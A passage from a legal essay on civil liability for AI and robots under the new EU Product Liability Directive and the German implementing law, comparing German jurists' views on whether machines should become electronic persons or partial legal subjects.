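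The Commission chose a weaker approach. In 2022 it proposed an AI Liability Directive. According to Wagner, who holds a chair of civil law at the Humboldt University in Berlin, the directive would have given victims access to evidence and presumptions about causation under national tort law. It would not have introduced strict liability for operators. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, which Wagner considers the right decision.

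The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, remained. As first published, it applied to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union's *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), a correction in the EU's official journal, changed this to "after 8 December", so the directive also covers products placed on the market on 9 December.

The German government introduced its implementing bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), in February 2026. The Bundestag passed the law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), and it takes effect on 9 December, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). The section numbers below are from the February bill, which the Bundestag could have amended before passing it.

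### Gaps that the new product liability law closes

Section 2 of the bill makes software a product however people obtain it, including through the cloud. This settles the dispute about robots without a body. Free and open-source software remains exempt if someone develops or supplies it outside a business.

A manufacturer can no longer easily blame what a robot learned after the sale. Under section 7, a court deciding whether a product was defective must consider the effects of the product's ability to keep learning. If the manufacturer keeps control through updates, section 8 also moves the date for judging the defect to when that control ends. A manufacturer can be liable for a faulty update or for failing to supply one needed for safety. If an update in the mower's third year makes it worse at recognising feet, the manufacturer cannot rely on the mower having been safe when it left the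 factory.

Wendehorst argued in 2020 that real liability gaps had less to do with unpredictable AI than with networked devices, updates and new kinds of damage such as harm to privacy. The bill deals with much of the networking problem. In the Bundesregierung's example, a self-driving car crashes because a navigation service fails. The car's manufacturer and the service provider are both liable if the manufacturer agreed to the connection and the service was defective. The victim can claim the whole sum from either, and the two then divide it between themselves.

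Evidence also becomes easier to obtain. If the child's claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses. It also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the injury. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the child needs to show only that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the injury.

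The new rules also limit how far an electronic person could shield a manufacturer from liability. Under section 14, a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. Wagner points out that member states may depart from the directive only where it allows them to. Germany could therefore hardly make the lawn robot liable in place of its manufacturer, although it could still try to relieve the owner of liability.

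### Gaps that remain

Section 23 applies the old law, the 1989 Act, to products placed on the market up to 8 December 2026. A lawn robot bought in the summer of 2026 will therefore still fall under that Act if it injures a child in 2030.

Product liability does not cover false information from a chatbot. In *Krone*, a case about a wrong health tip in a newspaper, the Court of Justice of the EU decided that information is not a product. Wagner concludes from the recitals of the new directive that this also holds for chatbots, even if grossly wrong medical advice makes someone ill. Wagner defends the exclusion because a test for product defects cannot weigh freedom of information against the protection of personality. General tort law still applies, but the victim usually has to prove fault.

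The Act does not cover violations of privacy either. It also excludes property used only for work, so if a defective product causes a crash, the owner of a private car can use the Act but the owner of a delivery van cannot. Wagner calls this exclusion absurd. The Act also does not deal with a trading program that only loses its user's money, or with the bank's credit software.

An electronic person could in principle be liable in any of these cases, but the legislature would first have to decide that the victim should be compensated without proof of fault. For chatbots, this is a difficult question about free expression, and giving the chatbot legal status does not answer it.

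The gap closest to the one the European Parliament had in mind in 2017 also remains. If the lawn robot met every reasonable safety expectation and its owner was careful, nobody has to pay for the child's injury. The German legislature could extend the rule for car keepers to operators of dangerous robots and require insurance, or it could create an electronic person with a fund. Only the first option would give the child a claim beyond the money set aside.

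## Kersten compared with Beck, Spindler, Teubner, Schirmer and Auer

Kersten argues that a legislature may make a machine a legal subject, which leaves open whether it should and how far the machine's status should reach. Five other German jurists have worked on the same problem. None of them relies much on the claim that the constitution forbids such a status. They disagree mostly about whether it would be useful.

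### Whether the law may do it

Susanne Beck, a professor of criminal law, is closest to Kersten on this point. In her talk *Sinn und Unsinn von Statusfragen* (the sense and nonsense of questions about status), she assumes that people ascribe moral or legal status rather than discover it. On that view, a legislature can stipulate a status for machines because it is useful. Kersten reaches much the same result through Kelsen.

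Gunther Teubner, a private-law scholar and legal sociologist in Frankfurt, looks for something in society that the law should recognise. In *Digitale Rechtssubjekte?* (Teubner 2019), he starts with companies. Following sociologists such as Niklas Luhmann, he regards a company as a chain of messages rather than a group of people. The company becomes an actor when these messages describe the company itself and people attribute actions to it. In his view, software agents, which are flows of information, can become actors in a similar way if people understand their output as messages. They do not need intelligence, feelings or a soul.

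Alfons Bora, a sociologist of law who supports Teubner, explains how Teubner's view differs from Kelsen's. Kelsen holds that legal scholarship constructs the person, while Bora (2019), in *Kommunikationsadressen als digitale Rechtssubjekte*, holds that communication does so before any lawyer gets involved. This gives Teubner a reason to consider software agents and not statues, which Kersten has to derive from his appeal to interests.

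In *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten*, a reply to Teubner, the legal theorist Marietta Auer (2019) objects that a system does not need legal capacity merely because it communicates. Otherwise ecosystems and communities of plants and animals would need it too. Auer adds that she would personally prefer forests, ponds and mudflats with legal capacity to software with it. The joke suggests that she does not think legal capacity is reserved for humans.

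Teubner finds it contradictory to let companies delegate decisions to algorithms and then invoke human dignity against giving the algorithms any legal status. He argues that if the delegation were unconstitutional, the law would have to ban it. Auer answers that only humans have dignity and that there is nothing to ban, because in the legal sense only humans make autonomous decisions. Kersten can accept that only humans have dignity.

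### What a separate status would gain and cost

Beck compares six possible positions for a robot, which could be treated as a tool, a messenger, an agent, an animal, a company or a human. Such comparisons save work because, if a robot is like a company, lawyers can reuse existing rules and arguments and get some idea from history of what might go wrong. A familiar status may also support people's moral intuitions and so make people more likely to follow the rules.

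But a comparison can also bring in issues that do not fit. If lawyers treat a lawn robot like a dog, they get a ready-made rule on the keeper's liability, but they also invite an irrelevant debate about suffering. Beck warns that people tend to look only at the similarities or only at the differences, and that science fiction has distorted their intuitions about robots. Asking about status is therefore most useful when an existing category nearly fits. Beck recommends creating a separate status for new kinds of entity instead of stretching an analogy.

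The legislature could also write a rule for each problem instead of creating a status. Beck expects such rules to be more precise, but to require many separate debates and produce no consistent overall scheme. Germany, for example, has strict liability for car keepers but no similar rule for lawn robots.

Beck's compromise is an electronic person. Programmers, manufacturers, sellers and users would pay into a fund for damages, and the machine might earn a "wage". It would deal with others in its own name, be liable for what it does in those dealings and have rights to that extent. A register like the one for companies would list its details. Lawmakers would use human concepts such as guilt or intelligence only where unavoidable, and otherwise neutral ones such as liability and attribution.

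The victim could still claim against anyone involved who provably made a mistake, so the fund would supplement human liability rather than replace it.

Beckers and Teubner quote a more detailed version from Beck's writings. The capital required would depend on where the machine works, how dangerous it is, what it can do and how autonomous it is. Manufacturers and users would have to provide the money before anyone used the machine in public, and selling the machine would not affect its status. The passage shows no change of view, although it no longer mentions programmers and sellers among those who pay.

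Beckers and Teubner present Beck's proposal as a plan for full legal personality. That seems too strong, because in the talk Beck ties the machine's rights to the area in which it acts and is liable. A machine with a fund and a few matching rights has partial legal capacity, and Kersten's formula of a sum of rights and duties describes it well.

### Changing liability law instead

Gerald Spindler, who taught business law in Göttingen, asked in a 2015 article in the journal *Computer und Recht* whether robots require new categories of liability. His 2016 lecture slides, *Selbststeuernde Fahrzeuge*, treat self-driving cars as part of the wider subject of robots and intelligent agents. Their software learns and is not fully predictable, but it cannot fundamentally reprogram itself.

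Spindler sees this unpredictability as a reason to keep the existing strict liability of car keepers. The rule was introduced for a dangerous technology that nobody could completely control, which also fairly describes a self-driving car. Pedestrians can hardly protect themselves, while the keeper decides whether to use the car.

Spindler considers the objection that strict liability holds back innovation. He accepts it for the early phase of industrialisation, but points out that cars came into mass use under strict liability. The law also caps what keepers owe, and insurers can pool what they learn from accidents and put pressure on manufacturers.

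Drivers' liability is harder to settle, because it depends on negligence and drivers can blame the software. Spindler would usually excuse a driver who took every reasonable precaution, such as installing updates and watching the system. But if the driver must be ready to take over at every moment, the car is not really driving itself. Spindler would make the driver, not the victim, prove that the software was at fault, and he wants cars to keep technical logs.

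He sees more need for reform where no strict liability exists. Victims there struggle to prove what caused the damage, and he suggests combining regulatory supervision, liability rules and technical standards. His later chapter, *User Liability and Strict Liability in the Internet of Things* (Spindler 2019), also treats robots as a matter of liability.

Spindler's lecture does not discuss legal status for machines, so it does not show that he opposes electronic persons. But he proposes a remedy for each problem he identifies, and none requires the car to be a legal subject. His remedies count against the claim that electronic persons are the only way to deal with unpredictable software. Kersten's theory is compatible with these remedies, because a legislature that weighs the interests involved may well decide that a car should have no duties.

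### Three risks and one partial legal subject

Teubner distinguishes three risks. The autonomy risk comes from decisions that software makes by itself, the association risk from close cooperation between a human and software, and the networking risk from programs that interact with many other programs. He proposes partial legal capacity for the software only in response to the autonomy risk.

Software is autonomous in his legal sense if it meets three conditions:

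- its programming requires it to choose between alternatives;
- it has to make the choice by optimising several criteria;
- a programmer can neither explain its behaviour afterwards nor predict it, but can only correct it after the event.

The hospital's purchasing program would qualify if it weighed price against delivery time and nobody could explain why it ordered 40,000 syringes. It would not need to be conscious or even able to learn on its own.

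The program would then have just enough legal capacity to act for someone else. In contract law, it would make its own declaration in the hospital's name, as a human agent does. If a bank used software to perform a contract, the software would count as the bank's helper under section 278 BGB, and the bank would be liable for the software's mistakes as it is for an employee's. In tort law, the operator would be liable for the software's wrongful decisions.

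The hospital owes the price of the syringes in the first case, and the operator pays in the second and third. Teubner's software therefore needs no fund, unlike in Beck's proposal and the European Parliament's 2017 suggestion. The common objection that robots have no money does little to weaken his proposal, because he wants software to be a legal subject so that a court can judge its conduct and attribute it to someone who can pay.

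Teubner prefers this to ordinary strict liability because strict liability is meant for dangerous objects whose use is lawful. An autonomous program creates a different risk, which is that it will make a wrong decision. If it publishes a damaging statement about someone, a court has to weigh that person's rights against freedom of expression before it can find the statement unlawful. Strict liability skips this step, and it usually does not cover purely financial loss.

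These are good arguments for chatbots and trading programs, but not for the lawn robot. Strict liability typically covers physical injuries like the child's, and the child would gain nothing from a debate about whether the robot had decided wrongfully.

The association risk arises, for example, when a journalist and a program write an article together and nobody can tell whose contribution made it defamatory. Giving the program legal capacity would not help, because it would still be unclear whether the program had done anything wrong. Teubner suggests attributing the act to the human and the software as a unit, and admits that nobody has tried this.

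When programs are networked, there may be no identifiable actor. Beckers and Teubner give the example of 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms behaved uncontrollably and share prices in New York briefly collapsed. If each algorithm were a person, the victims would still have to find the one responsible. For such cases, Teubner wants the state to define risk pools whose members must contribute.

### Liability regimes and Kersten's relations

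Beckers and Teubner propose a liability regime for each of the three risks. Operators are liable for individual software agents. For close combinations of humans and AI, which they call hybrids, the victim can bring the claim in one place and the participants share the loss. A fund compensates victims of networked systems, partly from money collected in advance and partly from contributions made after the damage.

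Of Kersten's instrumental, symbiotic and autonomous relations, only the autonomous relation has a clear counterpart among these regimes, in the regime for individual agents. Instrumental relations need no new regime. The symbiotic relation between a patient and a pacemaker is not much like the hybrid of a journalist and a writing program, where the question is who pays when their joint product harms a third person. The networked systems match none of the three relations, though Kersten discusses swarms separately in his 2017 article.

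The two schemes don't match because Kersten sorts relations between humans and machines to find out when a legal status is worth considering, while Beckers and Teubner sort cases by what prevents a victim from holding someone liable. Their scheme is more useful to a judge deciding a damages claim, but Kersten's also covers questions unrelated to damage, such as how to protect an implant.

Beckers and Teubner propose that future legislation make hybrids of humans and software full legal subjects, which would give hybrids the widest status under their regimes. They reject full legal capacity for software alone, at least for now, because it makes decisions in the interests of people and companies. If it had full capacity, its own capital would lie idle, and manufacturers and users might escape liability. They would reconsider if programs began to trade for their own profit, as "digital entrepreneurs".

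### Robots as agents in a human-centred law

Jan-Erik Schirmer proposed in *JuristenZeitung* in 2016 that the law treat robots as agents with partial legal capacity. Hawighorst lists the article among those in favour of a legal status for AI. Like Teubner's software, Schirmer's robot would act for someone else. It would have only the capacity it needs for that role.

In 2019 Schirmer combined this proposal with a defence of human-centred law. Consistent with that defence, he observed that courts hesitate to recognise legal subjects they cannot trace back to an individual human. An agent can be traced back fairly easily because it acts for a principal, who is a human or a company run by humans.

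Kersten does not require a machine's legal status to depend on a connection to a human. He and Schirmer would probably still agree that the hospital's purchasing program could have the legal power to order supplies and little else.

Kersten and Schirmer could disagree about a program that keeps trading after its owner has died without heirs. Kersten could argue for giving the program a limited legal status so that creditors have someone to sue. This would be harder to defend on Schirmer's grounds, because the program no longer acts for anybody. Such cases are rare, and German law makes the state the heir when nobody else inherits, so the disagreement is mostly about the reasons for granting legal status.

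### Auer's objections and Kersten

Auer argues that partial legal capacity is neither necessary nor suitable for dealing with the risks Teubner identifies. Some of her objections apply only to Teubner. Kersten does not claim that communication turns software into an actor, so he can agree with her that nothing follows from communication.

Auer's criticism of thresholds affects Kersten more. She says that deciding under uncertainty is merely a technical risk, also found in construction planning and road traffic. For her, autonomy in private law means being able to shape one's own life through law, for example by making contracts, which is different from behaving unpredictably. Kersten also singles out autonomous machines, so he has to say which ones he means. But he can draw the line wherever a status would be useful, without claiming that the machine has become autonomous in Auer's sense.

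Auer's point about incentives is stronger. The threat of liability is meant to keep human agents from exceeding their authority, but it is pointless for software when a programmer can build the limit in. This is convincing for the syringes, since a maximum order is easy to program, but less so for a duty not to mislead customers, which nobody can reduce to a number.

Auer's point gives Kersten a further reason to prefer duties to pay over duties to behave in a certain way.

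Auer also disputes that an uncompensated loss calls for a remedy. She argues that damages are the exception in private law and that most accident victims bear their own losses, which nobody considers a scandal. Beckers and Teubner find this almost cynical. They reply that exempting autonomous software from liability subsidises its most dangerous feature and encourages companies to overuse the software.

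Auer is right that a loss alone proves nothing, but the bank that escapes liability by replacing an employee with software is a harder case for her. She rejects the comparison between employee and software because a bank cannot discipline software by demanding its money back. But the bank's liability to its customer does not depend on recovering money from the employee, so the customer's complaint about unequal treatment still stands.

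The strongest objection to Kersten is that the law can assign responsibility without creating a new legal subject. Auer notes that product liability applies to a manufacturer whatever its legal form. She expects courts to develop stricter duties of care and rules on the burden of proof as software becomes more complex. Because Kersten ties legal status to interests, he needs to show a case in which a status serves some interest better than such rules would, not just that the law permits the status.

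### The German debate in 2026

Beckers and Teubner report that the Deutscher Juristentag, a large congress at which German jurists vote on proposals for reform, unanimously rejected the electronic person in 2022. Jurists still write about the subject, though. Maatz's *Schriftenverzeichnis* lists two entries in a 2026 commentary on AI law, one on the legal subjectivity of electronic persons and the other on their partial capacity.

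Hawighorst concludes that legal personality for AI is feasible in theory and could clarify some issues in contract and liability law, but is not currently necessary. It would take considerable legislative effort, and whether to make that effort is a political and normative choice. Her book covers literature only up to July 2025, before Germany passed its new product liability law. That law probably weakens the case for electronic persons further.

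Hawighorst observes that people call both a simple spam filter and an advanced humanoid robot "AI", so a legal status for AI in general would be absurdly broad. She would limit it to autonomous systems that deal with others directly, and require them to have a register entry, a human representative and money to meet claims. She sees no need for protective rights based on morality, and says an AI could not be allowed to vote, exercise state power or be an employer. Kersten's theory permits this kind of graded status, though Hawighorst does not think Germany needs it yet.

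| Jurist | May the law make a machine a legal subject? | Should it? | How far should the status reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kersten | Yes | Depends on the interests involved | As far as each right or duty is useful |
| Beck | Yes, by stipulation | Yes, as a compromise | A fund, liability and matching rights |
| Spindler | Not discussed in the lecture | Not discussed; prefers strict liability and easier proof | No status proposed |
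| Teubner | Yes | Yes, for the autonomy risk | Acting for an operator, who pays |
| Schirmer | Yes, within a human-centred law | Yes | Partial capacity as an agent |
| Auer | Does not argue that it is forbidden | No | No status |
| Hawighorst | Yes, within constitutional limits | Not necessary at present | Autonomous systems that deal with others directly |
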